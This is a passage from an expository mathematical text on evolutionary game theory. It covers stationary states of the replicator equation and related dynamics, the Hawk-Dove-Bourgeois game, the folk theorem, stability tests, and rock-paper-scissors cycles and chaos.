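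Weak payoff positivity implies that if a population starts with all strategies in use and converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium state. Otherwise some strategy would earn more than the average at the limit and have a positive growth rate there. By continuity, its share would grow exponentially for as long as the population stayed close to the limit, which cannot continue forever because a share cannot exceed 1. Weibull's lecture gives the same conclusion for any state that nearby populations stay close to. But weak payoff positivity does not determine which of two strategies grows faster, so the proof that dominated strategies die out does not extend to weakly payoff-positive dynamics.

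## Stationary states: equal payoffs among the strategies in use

A population state is stationary if and only if all the strategies in use earn the same payoff. *Combinator Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Edhan and colleagues, 2026) credits this theorem to Proposition 5.9 of Weibull's 1995 textbook, which is in a chapter on games between several populations.

The theorem places no condition on absent strategies, so a population in which everyone uses one strategy is stationary in every game, even if another strategy would earn more.

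The theorem also matters for populations that are still changing. If a population converges to a state, that state must be stationary, so a complete list of stationary states includes every state the population could converge to.

### Proof from the replicator equation

Suppose x is stationary, so x_i (u_i(x) − ū(x)) = 0 for every strategy i. If strategy i is in use, x_i is positive, so u_i(x) = ū(x). All strategies in use therefore earn the same payoff, the population average.

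Conversely, suppose all the strategies in use earn the same payoff c. The average payoff ū is a weighted mean of their payoffs, so it is also c. Every strategy in use then has u_i − ū = 0, and every absent strategy has x_i = 0, so no share changes.

This proof uses only the form of the equation, so it holds for any game, and it still holds if the equation includes a positive speed factor.

### Proof from payoff monotonicity

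The same theorem holds for any dynamic with three properties:

1. No inflow: the share of an absent strategy stays at zero.
2. Conservation: the changes in all the shares add up to zero.
3. Payoff monotonicity: the growth rates of the strategies in use are in the same order as their payoffs.

At a stationary state, every strategy in use has a growth rate of zero. If one of them earned more than another, monotonicity alone would give it a higher growth rate, so they must all earn the same.

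For the converse, suppose that all the strategies in use earn the same payoff. By monotonicity, they have the same growth rate g, so the share of each strategy i in use changes at rate x_i g. These rates add up to g because the shares add up to one. Absent strategies contribute nothing, since there is no inflow, and conservation makes the total change zero. Therefore g = 0, and the state is stationary.

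Sandholm (2013) proves the theorem this way for all the imitative dynamics he considers in *Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"*. He calls the stationary states restricted equilibria because each is a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game in which agents can use only the strategies in the support.

The proof does not require growth rates to be continuous, so it covers the imitate-the-better rule, whose growth rates jump when one payoff overtakes another.

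The theorem can fail if any one of the three properties is missing. The rule in the previous section by which agents look at three others is not payoff monotone, and it has a stationary mixture in which A earns more than B. Conservation fails if the variables are numbers of individuals instead of shares. If every type then earns 3, payoffs are equal but all the numbers grow at the rate 3. And if a few offspring of Doves are Hawks, an all-Dove population starts to change, although only one strategy was in use.

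### Finding every stationary state

In a matrix game, the theorem reduces the search for stationary states to linear algebra. For a given support of k strategies, the unknowns are the k shares. Setting the strategies' payoffs equal gives k − 1 linear equations, and requiring the shares to add up to one gives another. A solution is a stationary state with this support if all k shares are positive. If any share is negative, the solution does not describe a population. If none is negative but some are zero, it belongs to a smaller support. Solving the equations for every possible support gives all the stationary states.

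For two strategies i and j, the solution has a simple form. Let p = a_ij − a_jj be the amount by which a rare user of i earns more than the j users around it, and let q = a_ji − a_ii be the same quantity for a rare user of j among i users. The two strategies earn the same when

x_i = p/(p + q).

Both shares are positive exactly when p and q have the same sign, so either each strategy does better than the other when rare or each does worse. In the Hawk-Dove game, a rare Hawk earns 5 − 4 = 1 more than the Doves and a rare Dove earns 3 − 1 = 2 more than the Hawks, so the Hawk share is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3.

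A system of k linear equations in k unknowns has exactly one solution unless its determinant is zero. The determinant is zero only for exceptional payoffs, and an arbitrarily small change in those payoffs can make it nonzero. So each support generically has at most one stationary state, as Hofbauer and Sigmund note. A game with n strategies has 2^n − 1 possible supports, so it generically has at most that many stationary states.

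Some games reach this maximum, such as the one in which agents earn 1 when they meet someone using their own strategy and 0 otherwise. In this game u_i = x_i, so a state is stationary exactly when all the strategies in use are equally common. Each support has one such state, which makes 7 with three strategies and 1,023 with ten.

Comparing rows of the payoff matrix can shorten the search for stationary states. If one strategy in a candidate support earns more than another against every member of that support, the two cannot earn equal payoffs in any state with that support, so no such state is stationary.

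The same bound holds in genetic models of selection and recombination, but it is much harder to prove there. Recombination can produce types that were absent, so the stationary states cannot be counted one support at a time. Feldman and Karlin conjectured that these models have at most 2^n − 1 isolated stationary states for n gene combinations. The best earlier bound was 3^(n−1), which for n = 4 gives 27 instead of 15. Altenberg (2009), in *Proof of the Feldman-Karlin Conjecture on the Maximum Number of Equilibria*, proved the conjecture and constructed a model with mutation that reaches the bound for every n.

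### Hawk, Dove and Bourgeois

The standard extension of Hawk-Dove adds Bourgeois, a strategy that depends on ownership. According to a teaching page from the College of the Holy Cross, a Bourgeois fights like a Hawk for a resource it owns but only displays when the other animal owns it. Each animal is the owner in half of its contests.

| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Dove | against Bourgeois |
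| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Dove | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Bourgeois | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |

The new entries are averages of the old ones. When a Bourgeois meets a Hawk, it fights and earns 1 if it is the owner, and yields and earns 3 if it is not. Its average is 2. Two Bourgeois never fight, so the owner earns 5 and the other earns 3, for an average of 4. A lecture slide from the University of Maryland gives the general table for a prize V and an injury cost C. With V = 2 and C = 6, adding 3 to every entry of that table gives the table above.

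Let h, d and b be the shares of Hawks, Doves and Bourgeois. The payoffs are

u_H = h + 5d + 3b,
u_D = 3h + 4d + 3.5b,
u_B = 2h + 4.5d + 4b.

Against Hawks and Doves, a Bourgeois earns exactly halfway between what a Hawk and a Dove earn. Against another Bourgeois it earns 4, which is 0.75 more than the halfway point of 3.25. Hence

u_B = (u_H + u_D)/2 + 0.75b.

There are seven possible supports to check.

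| Strategies in use | Comparing payoffs | Stationary state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | only one payoff, 1 | all Hawk |
| Dove | only one payoff, 4 | all Dove |
| Bourgeois | only one payoff, 4 | all Bourgeois |
| Hawk, Dove | equal when 1 − 3h = 0 | 1/3 Hawk, 2/3 Dove |
| Hawk, Bourgeois | Bourgeois always earns 1 more | none |
| Dove, Bourgeois | Bourgeois always earns 0.5 more | none |
| Hawk, Dove, Bourgeois | equal only when b = 0 | none |

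Equal payoffs among all three strategies would require 0.75b = 0, but b is positive when all three are in use, so no such state is stationary. The solution h = 1/3, d = 2/3, b = 0 to the linear equations is the Hawk-Dove mixture, which uses only two strategies. The game therefore has exactly four stationary states, of which only the mixture and the all-Bourgeois population are Nash equilibrium states.

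Hofbauer and Sigmund state that if no stationary state has all strategies in use, every solution of the replicator equation that starts with all of them in use approaches the boundary of the state space, where at least one is missing. The game with Hawks, Doves and Bourgeois has no stationary state with all three in use, so even if a population starts with equal numbers of each, the smallest of the three shares goes to zero.

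A small change in the payoffs can add a fifth stationary state. Suppose that a Bourgeois loses 0.03 in payoff in every contest by finding out who the owner is. With all three strategies in use, equal payoffs now require 0.75b = 0.03, or b = 0.04. Setting u_H = u_D gives about 31.3% Hawks and 64.7% Doves. As the loss shrinks to zero, this state moves towards the Hawk-Dove mixture and merges with it. If a Bourgeois instead received a small bonus, the equations would give a negative b, and there would be only four stationary states.

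### When payoffs tie

If the determinant is zero, the equations for a support have either no solution or infinitely many. The equations for Hawk and Bourgeois have no solution, because their payoffs differ by 1 whatever the shares. In the game from the previous section, A and B each earn 2 against both A and B, so every mixture of the two solves the equations and is stationary.

Ties also arise when a strategy specifies what to do in each of two roles. In the Bourgeois game, an animal can be an owner or an intruder and can fight or not in each role, which makes four strategies. The one missing from the table, which could be called Anti-Bourgeois, fights only as an intruder. With all four strategies available, an owner's payoff depends on how many of the others fight as intruders, and an intruder's payoff depends on how many fight as owners. All four strategies earn the same when each of these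 shares is one third. The following states satisfy both conditions:

- t Hawks,
- 1/3 − t Bourgeois,
- 1/3 − t Anti-Bourgeois,
- 1/3 + t Doves,

for any t from 0 to 1/3. Every strategy earns 11/3 at each of these states. At t = 1/3 the state is the Hawk-Dove mixture, so this isolated stationary state of the three-strategy game becomes one end of a line of stationary states when Anti-Bourgeois is added.

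Hofbauer and Sigmund find the same structure in other games with two roles and two actions in each, as long as neither action is always better in either role. In this example, the product of the Hawk and Dove shares divided by the product of the Bourgeois and Anti-Bourgeois shares stays constant under the replicator equation. For each positive value of this ratio, there is exactly one stationary state with all four strategies in use. *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Kohli and Haslam, 2016) fully describes the stationary states in a four-strategy version with arbitrary payoffs.

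### Two populations

When members of one population meet only members of another, each population has its own replicator equation and average payoff. Both proofs apply to each population separately, because the shares within each population sum to one. A pair of states is therefore stationary exactly when, within each population, all the strategies in use earn the same payoff. This payoff may differ between the two populations.

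In Hawk-Dove with two populations, let x and y be the Hawk shares. A Hawk in one population meets only members of the other, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 3x).

There are five stationary states. In four of them, each population is all Hawks or all Doves, and in the fifth, both populations are one third Hawks. Where one population is all Hawks and the other all Doves, the Hawks earn 5 and the Doves earn 3. The state with x = 1/3 and y = 1 is not stationary. The second population does not change there, but in the first a Dove earns 3 and a Hawk earns 1, so x falls.

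Except for special payoffs, both populations use the same number of strategies at a stationary state. If one population uses k strategies, their equal payoffs give k − 1 equations for the shares in the other population. If the other uses l strategies, it has l − 1 free shares, since the last one follows from the rest. Unless k = l, one of the populations has fewer free shares than equations they must satisfy, and only exceptional payoffs allow a solution. With three strategies each, there are 49 pairs of supports, but only 19 pairs have supports of equal size: 9 of one strategy against one, 9 of two against two, and 1 of three against three. Generically, there are therefore at most 19 stationary states.

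Dividing each population's equations by its own average payoff can change the paths, as it does in Matching Pennies, but leaves the stationary states unchanged.

### Separate generations

If payoffs are positive numbers of offspring, the share of strategy i in the next generation is x_i u_i/ū. A strategy in use keeps its share exactly when u_i = ū, and the share of an absent strategy stays at zero. This discrete-time map therefore has the same stationary states as the replicator equation.

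With two strategies, the population always converges under this map. If r is the ratio of the two shares, the next ratio is r·u_1/u_2, which increases with r when payoffs are positive. If one population has a larger share of Hawks than another, it therefore still has a larger share in the next generation, so a population on one side of a stationary state cannot jump to the other side. In the Hawk-Dove game, the next Hawk share is h(5 − 4h)/(4 − 3h²), and near the stationary state h = 1/3, each generation multiplies the distance to it by about 9/11.

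Three strategies allow more complicated motion. Hofbauer and Sigmund add a constant background payoff c to every payoff in the map, which does not change the stationary states. In one of their examples, a rock-scissors-paper game has rows (0, 4, −2), (−2, 0, 4) and (13.75, −11.75, 0), and c = 13. At equal shares, every strategy earns 2/3 before the background is added, so this state is stationary, but the population can end up moving around it on a closed curve. Near this state, each step of the map moves the population slightly outwards, although the differential equation would move it inwards. If c is above 13.75, the steps are small enough that nearby populations converge to the state. With four strategies, even the differential equation has chaotic attractors in numerical simulations.

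Other discrete versions can cycle with only two strategies. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three maps with step length δ, all of which approach the replicator equation as δ shrinks. They apply the maps to a game in which agents earn nothing when their strategies match and a positive payoff when they differ. All three maps have the same stationary states, including one mixed state, p, in which both strategies are in use.

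| Map | Next share of strategy i | Behaviour when δ is large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Births | x_i(1 + δu_i)/(1 + δū) | always converges to p |
| Imitation of better-paid agents | x_i + δx_i(u_i − ū) | does not settle at p if p is between 1/3 and 2/3; chaotic if p is between about 0.44 and 0.56 |
| Exponential weights, a learning algorithm | x_i e^(δu_i), divided by the sum of these terms | chaotic, or a cycle of two states if p = 1/2 |

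The births map is the offspring rule with a background payoff of 1/δ. For the imitation map, δ has an upper limit because longer steps would produce negative shares.

A cycle under the imitation map is easy to check by hand. Take the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, in which a Hawk earns 1 − 2h more than a Dove and the mixed stationary state is one half Hawks. Multiply all payoffs by 16/3 and let δ = 1, so that the next Hawk share is

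h + (16/3) h(1 − h)(1 − 2h).

The share h jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 and back to 1/4. After a small disturbance, the population returns to this cycle. Multiplying the payoffs leaves the stationary state unchanged but makes the steps near it so long that they overshoot it.

Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, studied this map with payoffs of 1 for two cooperators, 0 for two defectors, S for a cooperator who meets a defector and T for the defector. They found only convergence to stationary states in the range that most studies use, with T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1, and found cycles and chaos at larger payoffs. According to Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021), in *Periodic Orbit can be Evolutionarily Stable*, the mixed stationary state S/(S + T − 1) loses its stability when S(T − 1)/(S + T − 1) rises above 2.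 In *Deciphering chaos in evolutionary games* (2021), they simulate the game with S = 5.34 and T = 7.50, where this quantity is about 2.9. Two populations starting at 0.450 and 0.452, on either side of the stationary state at 0.451, both follow chaotic paths.

*Weight of fitness deviation governs strict physical chaos in replicator dynamics* (2017) treats the strength of selection as a parameter, a weight that multiplies the payoff advantage. Changing this weight can produce chaos in games that would not otherwise show it. A positive weight leaves the stationary states unchanged, since an advantage of zero remains zero.

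When a population cycles under the replicator equation, the strategies in use earn equal payoffs on average over each full cycle. The logarithm of each positive share returns to its starting value, so u_i − ū averages zero over the cycle. If payoffs come from random pairing, they are linear in the shares, and the time average of the states along the cycle is also a stationary state.

Under the offspring map, the same argument shows that the geometric means of the strategies' payoffs over the cycle are equal. For the imitation map with two strategies, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty find that the payoff differences sum to zero over a cycle when each generation's difference is weighted by the probability that two randomly chosen agents use different strategies.

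## Stationary, Nash and stable: three different properties

A stationary state need not be a Nash equilibrium state, because stationarity places no condition on absent strategies. The all-Dove population, for example, is stationary but not Nash. A stationary state is stable if every population that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if those populations also converge to it.

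### The four states of Hawk, Dove and Bourgeois

The game with Hawks, Doves and Bourgeois has four stationary states, and they differ in the other two properties.

| Stationary state | Average payoff | Payoff of absent strategies | Nash | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all Hawk | 1 | Dove 3, Bourgeois 2 | no | no |
| all Dove | 4 | Hawk 5, Bourgeois 4.5 | no | no |
| 1/3 Hawk, 2/3 Dove | 11/3 | Bourgeois 11/3 | yes | no |
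| all Bourgeois | 4 | Hawk 3, Dove 3.5 | yes | yes, asymptotically |

The Hawk-Dove mixture is a Nash equilibrium state only because of a tie. A single Bourgeois among Hawks and Doves earns exactly what they earn. The tie breaks once there are several, because two Bourgeois never fight each other. Subtracting the payoff formulas gives

u_B − u_D = (1 − 3h)/2 and u_B − u_H = (2 − 3d)/2.

A Bourgeois therefore earns more than a Dove when fewer than a third of the population are Hawks, and more than a Hawk when fewer than two thirds are Doves. Suppose one agent in a hundred switches to Bourgeois, with Hawks and Doves switching in proportion to their numbers. That leaves 33% Hawks and 66% Doves, so Bourgeois now earns the most. It continues to earn the most, because if the Hawk share climbed back to one third, Hawks would earn less than the other two strategies and lose share again, and the same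 goes for Doves at two thirds. The Bourgeois share rises until everyone is a Bourgeois.

The escape is slow because a rare Bourgeois strategy with share b has a per-capita growth rate of only about 0.75b, so its share takes about 70 units of time to rise from 1% to 2%. If the Hawk share is slightly off one third, the gap halves in about one unit. A population could therefore look settled at the mixture for a long time while the Bourgeois share was still small.

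### The folk theorem

Four facts connect the Nash condition with the replicator equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that these facts are sometimes called the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. A Nash equilibrium state is strict if everyone uses the same strategy and every other strategy would earn less.

- Every Nash equilibrium state is stationary.
- Every stable stationary state is a Nash equilibrium state.
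- If a population starts with all strategies in use and converges to a state, that state is a Nash equilibrium state.
- Every strict Nash equilibrium state is asymptotically stable.

Nash states are stationary because every strategy in use earns the average payoff and so has a growth rate of zero. Strategies not in use stay at a share of zero.

Stable states are Nash by the same argument as for weakly payoff-positive dynamics, and the replicator equation also gives a time limit. Let z be a stationary state at which some absent strategy i would earn 2c more than the average. In a region U around z, it still earns at least c more. If a population in U has a few users of i, their share obeys

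x_i(t) ≥ x_i(0) · e^(ct)

for as long as the population stays in U. A share cannot exceed 1, so the population leaves U by time ln(1/x_i(0))/c at the latest. Such populations exist as close to z as one likes, and therefore z is not stable. For example, Hawks among Doves earn at least 0.5 more than the average as long as they make up less than 13% of the population. Starting from one Hawk in a thousand, they pass 13% within ten units of time.

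The same estimate rules out convergence to z from a population with all strategies in use.

The proof that strictly dominated strategies die out also works near a strict equilibrium. If everyone uses strategy k at the equilibrium z, then near z every other strategy earns less than k by at least some constant c > 0. A population that starts near enough to z therefore stays near it, and the other strategies die out exponentially.

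None of the four implications holds in reverse. The all-Dove state is stationary but not Nash. In the game with Bourgeois, the Hawk-Dove mixture is Nash but not stable, and no population that uses all three strategies converges to it. Convergence would require the ratio b/√(hd) to fall to zero, but the ratio rises, because its logarithm grows at the positive rate u_B − (u_H + u_D)/2 = 0.75b. Without Bourgeois, the same mixture is asymptotically stable, but it is not strict because Hawks and Doves earn the same payoff there.

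Hofbauer and Sigmund add that the folk theorem holds for payoff-monotone dynamics too. They also use the replicator equation to prove that every game has a Nash equilibrium state, by adding a small constant inflow of each strategy and letting it shrink to zero.

### The growth rate of a rare strategy

Close to a stationary state z, an absent strategy i that appears with a small share changes according to

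dx_i/dt ≈ λ_i x_i, where λ_i = u_i(z) − ū(z).

λ_i is an eigenvalue of the replicator equation at z. Near a stationary state the equation is approximately linear, and an eigenvalue is the rate at which a particular kind of small disturbance grows, or shrinks if the rate is negative. For λ_i, that disturbance is the arrival of a few users of strategy i. A stationary state is a Nash equilibrium state exactly when none of these λ_i is positive.

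For Hawks and Doves in an all-Bourgeois population, the eigenvalues are −1 and −0.5, so both disappear. In an all-Hawk population, the eigenvalues are +2 for Doves and +1 for Bourgeois. For a Bourgeois at the Hawk-Dove mixture, the eigenvalue is zero. Its share would stay constant in the linear approximation, so the outcome depends on the smaller term 0.75b².

Suppose again that a Bourgeois loses 0.03 in every contest by finding out who the owner is. This cost breaks the tie, so the eigenvalue at the mixture becomes −0.03 and the mixture becomes asymptotically stable. The cost also adds a stationary state with 4% Bourgeois. This state is a Nash equilibrium state, since all three strategies are in use and earn the same, but it is unstable. With slightly more Bourgeois the strategy takes over, and with slightly fewer it dies out.

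### A test for stability

Eigenvalues for absent strategies show whether outsiders can enter. A stability test also has to cover changes in the balance between the strategies in use. Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, works with a pair of conditions from Taylor and Jonker's 1978 paper. In a matrix game, a stationary state z passes if

1. every absent strategy earns strictly less than the strategies in use, and
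2. the payoff matrix is negative definite on the support. This means that for every list y of changes in the shares of the strategies in use, not all zero and adding up to zero, the sum of y_i a_ij y_j over all i and j is negative.

That sum, written y·Ay, is the effect of the changes on each strategy's payoff, weighted by how many users the strategy gains or loses. It is negative when strategies that gain users lose payoff relative to those that lose users. If a share ε switches from Dove to Hawk, y·Ay is (1 − 5 − 3 + 4)ε² = −3ε², so the Hawk-Dove mixture passes the test in the two-strategy game. When Bourgeois is also available, the mixture fails the condition on absent strategies. When only one strategy is in use, no such list y exists, and the test reduces to strictness.

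To see why the test works for the replicator equation, consider the function

L(x) = z_1 ln x_1 + ... + z_n ln x_n,

where the sum includes only strategies in use at z. Among all population states, L is largest at x = z. With y = x − z, its rate of change is

dL/dt = (sum of z_i u_i(x)) − ū(x) = −y·Ay − (sum of y_i u_i(z)).

If all strategies are in use at z, they all earn the same payoff there, so the last sum is zero because the y_i add up to zero. Because of negative definiteness, L then rises at every state other than z, so every population with all strategies in use converges to z. In the Hawk-Dove game, dL/dt is 3(h − 1/3)².

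If some strategies are absent at z, minus the last sum equals the total of x_j(ū(z) − u_j(z)) over those strategies j, which is positive whenever any of them has a positive share. The term −y·Ay can now be negative, but only through products of the share of a strategy absent at z with another small number. Close to z these products are too small to outweigh that total, so L still rises.

The test also works for most smooth payoff-monotone dynamics. Ross Cressman showed in 1997 that near a stationary state with all strategies in use, the linear approximation of such a dynamic is a multiple of the replicator equation's. In degenerate cases the multiple can be zero, and then the linear approximation doesn't show whether the state is stable.

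With two populations, fewer states are stable. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that if members of each population meet only members of the other, a stationary state of the replicator equations is asymptotically stable exactly when it is strict. In Hawk-Dove with two populations, the strict states are the two with one population all Hawks and the other all Doves. The state with one third Hawks in both populations is Nash but unstable. Hawks in the same population never meet, so an extra Hawk doesn't lower the others' payoff. It makes Doves more common in the other population, which helps Hawks in the first.

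### Rock-paper-scissors

Under every payoff-monotone dynamic, rock-paper-scissors has the same four stationary states: the equal mixture and the three states in which everyone plays the same strategy. Let a win earn w, a tie 0 and a loss −l. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call the game good if w > l, standard if w = l, and bad if w < l. The equal mixture is the only Nash equilibrium state in all three versions of the game.

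For any changes y_1, y_2 and y_3 that add up to zero,

y·Ay = (w − l)(y_1 y_2 + y_2 y_3 + y_3 y_1) = −((w − l)/2)(y_1² + y_2² + y_3²),

because the square of y_1 + y_2 + y_3 is zero. The function L is now a third of the logarithm of the product of the three shares. Under the replicator equation, this product rises in the good game, stays constant in the standard game and falls in the bad game. Populations in the good game spiral in to the equal mixture. In the standard game they travel around it in closed loops, so the mixture is stable but not asymptotically stable. In the bad game they spiral outwards, and most of the population plays rock, then paper, then scissors, and so on without end. The average payoff at the equal mixture is (w − l)/3, which is negative in the bad game, while agents who mostly meet their own strategy earn about 0.

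A stable state can fail the test when payoffs differ between the three pairs. According to a theorem of Christopher Zeeman that Hofbauer and Sigmund describe, the interior stationary state attracts every population that uses all three strategies if the product of the three winning payoffs exceeds the product of the three losses. Suppose that every loss is 1, that rock and paper earn 4 when they win, and that scissors earn 0.5. The products are 8 and 1, so these populations converge to that state. But for a shift from scissors to paper, y·Ay is proportional to 1 − 0.5, which is positive, so the payoff matrix is not negative definite.

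The outcome in the bad game can be even further from equilibrium if other strategies are available. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) gives games that have a single Nash equilibrium state. From almost all starting states in these games, the replicator equation eliminates every strategy used at the equilibrium, and the population ends up cycling among three other strategies.

Payoff-monotone dynamics can also differ in which populations reach the equal mixture. In the earlier game with payoffs of 9 for a win, 4.5 for a tie and 1 for a loss, populations near the edge spiral in to the equal mixture under the replicator equation, but spiral outwards if f(u) = √u replaces the payoff u.

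Near the equal mixture, all payoffs are nearly equal, so f is nearly linear over their range. Viossat uses this to show that a population near the mixture spirals in or out just as it would under the replicator equation. Under that equation, the mixture attracts every population that uses all three strategies. When f is the square root, the mixture therefore attracts nearby populations, but it does not attract those near the edge.

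A convex f can have the opposite effect. If a win earns 3, a tie 1.6 and a loss 0, the replicator equation moves the population away from the mixture everywhere. With f(u) = u², populations near the mixture still move outwards, but those near the edge move inwards, so the population keeps circling between the two regions. The replicator equation with three strategies cannot produce such an isolated cycle.

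### Time averages

A population that circles the equal mixture without reaching it still visits each strategy equally often in the long run. The earlier argument for full cycles extends to paths that never repeat themselves. Integrating the growth rate of strategy i from time 0 to T and dividing by T gives

(ln x_i(T) − ln x_i(0))/T = (time average of u_i) − (time average of ū).

If every share stays above some positive level, the left side goes to zero as T grows. With payoffs from random pairing, the average state must then approach a stationary state with all strategies in use. If there is only one such state, the average converges to it.

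*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) applies the argument to chaotic paths that stay away from the boundary and finds that their time averages converge to the game's unique interior equilibrium. Staying away from the boundary is a sufficient condition, but time averages can converge without it under some related dynamics. In Matching Pennies, *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) finds that they converge even under a learning rule whose paths repeatedly touch the boundary.

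Under the replicator equation, time averages do not converge in bad rock-paper-scissors, where the population approaches the boundary. Suppose a win has payoff 1 and a loss has payoff −2. While almost everyone plays scissors, the share of paper shrinks at rate 2. Once rock has taken over, paper grows again, but only at rate 1, so it needs twice as long to recover. Each phase thus lasts about twice as long as the one before, and the latest phase makes up about half of the time elapsed. At the end of a rock phase, the average state is close to 4/7 rock, 2/7 scissors and 1/7 paper. At the end of the paper phase that follows, it is close to 4/7 paper, 2/7 rock and 1/7 scissors. The average keeps moving around a triangle called the Shapley triangle.

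### Dynamics that stop only at Nash equilibrium states

The replicator equation has stationary states that are not Nash because agents can only copy strategies already in use. A dynamic has Nash stationarity if its stationary states are exactly the Nash equilibrium states. Three well-known dynamics have this property, and in each, agents choose from the full list of strategies. The table shows how fast the Hawk share rises in the Hawk-Dove game when fewer than a third of the population are Hawks.

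| Dynamic | What a revising agent does | dh/dt for h < 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replicator | copies another agent | h(1 − h)(1 − 3h) |
| Pairwise comparison | picks any strategy and switches, more readily the more it earns than the current one | (1 − h)(1 − 3h) |
| Brown-von Neumann-Nash | picks any strategy and switches, more readily the more it earns than the average | (1 − h)²(1 − 3h) |
| Best response | switches to the strategy with the highest payoff | 1 − h |

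Only the replicator equation has the factor h, which keeps the all-Dove population stationary. Under each of the other three dynamics, Hawks enter at rate 1. The best response dynamic takes the Hawk share from 0 to exactly one third in ln 1.5 (about 0.4) units of time.

The Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic is

dx_i/dt = k_i − x_i (k_1 + ... + k_n),

where k_i is u_i − ū if strategy i earns more than the average and zero otherwise. At a Nash equilibrium state every k_i is zero and nothing changes. Conversely, suppose that a state is stationary and that the k_i add up to some K > 0. Then x_i = k_i/K, so k_i is positive for every strategy in use. Every strategy in use would then earn more than the average of their own payoffs, which is impossible. Hence K = 0, and the state is Nash.

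Under pairwise comparison, no agent leaves the strategies with the highest payoff for a lower one. If the state is not Nash, some agents earn less than the highest payoff and a fraction of them switch to the best strategies, so the combined share of those strategies rises. The best response dynamic is stationary only at states where the population already plays a best reply to itself.

To choose a best response, an agent must know every strategy's payoff. Under the Brown-von Neumann-Nash rule, it must know the population's average payoff. Under pairwise comparison, it has to know only its own payoff and that of one alternative. Sandholm calls the simplest version of pairwise comparison the Smith dynamic, which M. J. Smith introduced in 1984 to study road traffic.

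Alós-Ferrer and Hofbauer describe a family of dynamics that contains both the replicator equation and the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic. In this family, a strategy's gain is a function of its payoff advantage over the average, multiplied by a second function, c, of its share. They prove that the stationary states of every member depend on c(0), the value of c at a share of zero. If c(0) is zero, absent strategies stay absent, and the stationary states are those of the replicator equation. If c(0) is positive, any absent strategy that earns more than the average enters, so only the Nash equilibrium states are stationary.

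Sandholm proves that a state that passes the stability test is also asymptotically stable under the best response dynamic and under broad families that include the Smith and Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamics. These dynamics are not smooth enough for linear approximation, so he constructs a different function for each family that decreases as the population approaches the state.

The dynamics differ in borderline cases between stability and instability. In standard rock-paper-scissors, where the replicator equation produces closed loops, Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that populations converge to the equal mixture under the other three dynamics. A tie among best replies can also allow more than one path. At the mixture of Hawks and Doves, Bourgeois is one of the best replies, so the best response dynamic allows the population to stay there or head straight for the all-Bourgeois state.

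Nash stationarity does not imply convergence. In bad rock-paper-scissors, populations under the best response dynamic eventually cycle around the Shapley triangle, which the replicator equation's time averages also follow. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a more general result for dynamics that vary continuously with the game and always move the population towards a better reply. For each such dynamic, some games have a single Nash equilibrium state, with all strategies in use, that a whole region of starting populations never approaches.

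## Replacing payoff by another fitness measure

The proofs that order growth rates and identify stationary states rely on the form of the replicator equation, not on the fact that u_i is a payoff. Another quantity can therefore take its place, such as the square root of the food an animal gains or a score that a learner keeps for each of its options. This quantity is the strategy's effective fitness, F_i(x). If F̄(x) is the mean effective fitness, weighted by the shares, the equation becomes

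dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i(x) − F̄(x)).

### The general theorem and its premises

Two statements hold for every equation of this form:

1. Of two strategies in use, the one with the higher effective fitness has the higher growth rate.
2. A state is stationary if and only if all the strategies in use have the same effective fitness.

The growth rates of strategies i and j differ by F_i − F_j, which proves the first statement. The second follows from the earlier proof for payoffs, with F_i in place of u_i and F̄ in place of ū.

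The proof requires subtracting the same term from every strategy's fitness. That term must be the average fitness F̄, because growth rates of the form F_i − c(x) make the changes in the shares sum to F̄ − c(x), and this sum must be zero. The theorem fails for payoffs if the subtracted term differs between strategies. Suppose that Hawks die at a rate 0.4 higher than Doves do. A population with one fifth Hawks is then stationary, although a Hawk earns 4.2 and a Dove 3.8. Both statements of the theorem hold again if fitness includes the extra deaths, so that F_H = u_H − 0.4.

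The proof also requires that absent strategies stay absent. An unbounded fitness can break this premise even though the equation keeps the same form. If F_i = 1/x_i for each of n strategies, then x_i F_i = 1 and the equation becomes dx_i/dt = 1 − n x_i, so every strategy gains new users at a constant rate, even from a share of zero. To rule out this inflow, x_i F_i must go to zero as x_i does.

Results that depend only on differences in growth rates carry over from payoff to F. For example, if F_i exceeds F_j by at least some c > 0 at every state, strategy j dies out. Stability carries over as well. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) proves, for any fitness function and any state z with all strategies in use, that a measure of the distance between z and the population falls near z exactly when a mixture in the proportions z has higher fitness than the average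 at all nearby states.

Results that rely on payoffs being linear in the shares do not carry over to nonlinear fitness measures. Bruegger (2005), in *Replicator Dynamics with Frequency Dependent Stage Games*, lets each entry of the payoff matrix depend on the population state. In one of her examples, corruption becomes less risky for an official as more officials take bribes. She proves that the replicator equation has exactly one solution from each starting state if the entries are Lipschitz continuous, which means they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state.

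Bruegger finds that a game with two strategies can have both a stable and an unstable mixed state when the payoff matrix entries vary linearly with the strategies' shares. In Hawk-Dove, this can happen if fights become less harmful as they become more common. Suppose that a Hawk earns 1 + 2.2h against another Hawk, instead of 1, where h is the share of Hawks. The payoff difference between Hawks and Doves is then 1 − 3h + 2.2h², which is zero at about 58% and 78% Hawks. Populations that start with some Hawks but fewer than 78% converge to 58%, and those that start above 78% converge to all Hawks. With a constant payoff matrix, there cannot be exactly two stationary states with the same support.

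### The objection that every dynamic qualifies

Any dynamic without inflow satisfies the theorem if its own growth rates are used as F. The growth rates average zero, so F̄ = 0 and the replicator equation holds automatically. The theorem's first statement, that strategies with higher F have higher growth rates, is then true by definition.
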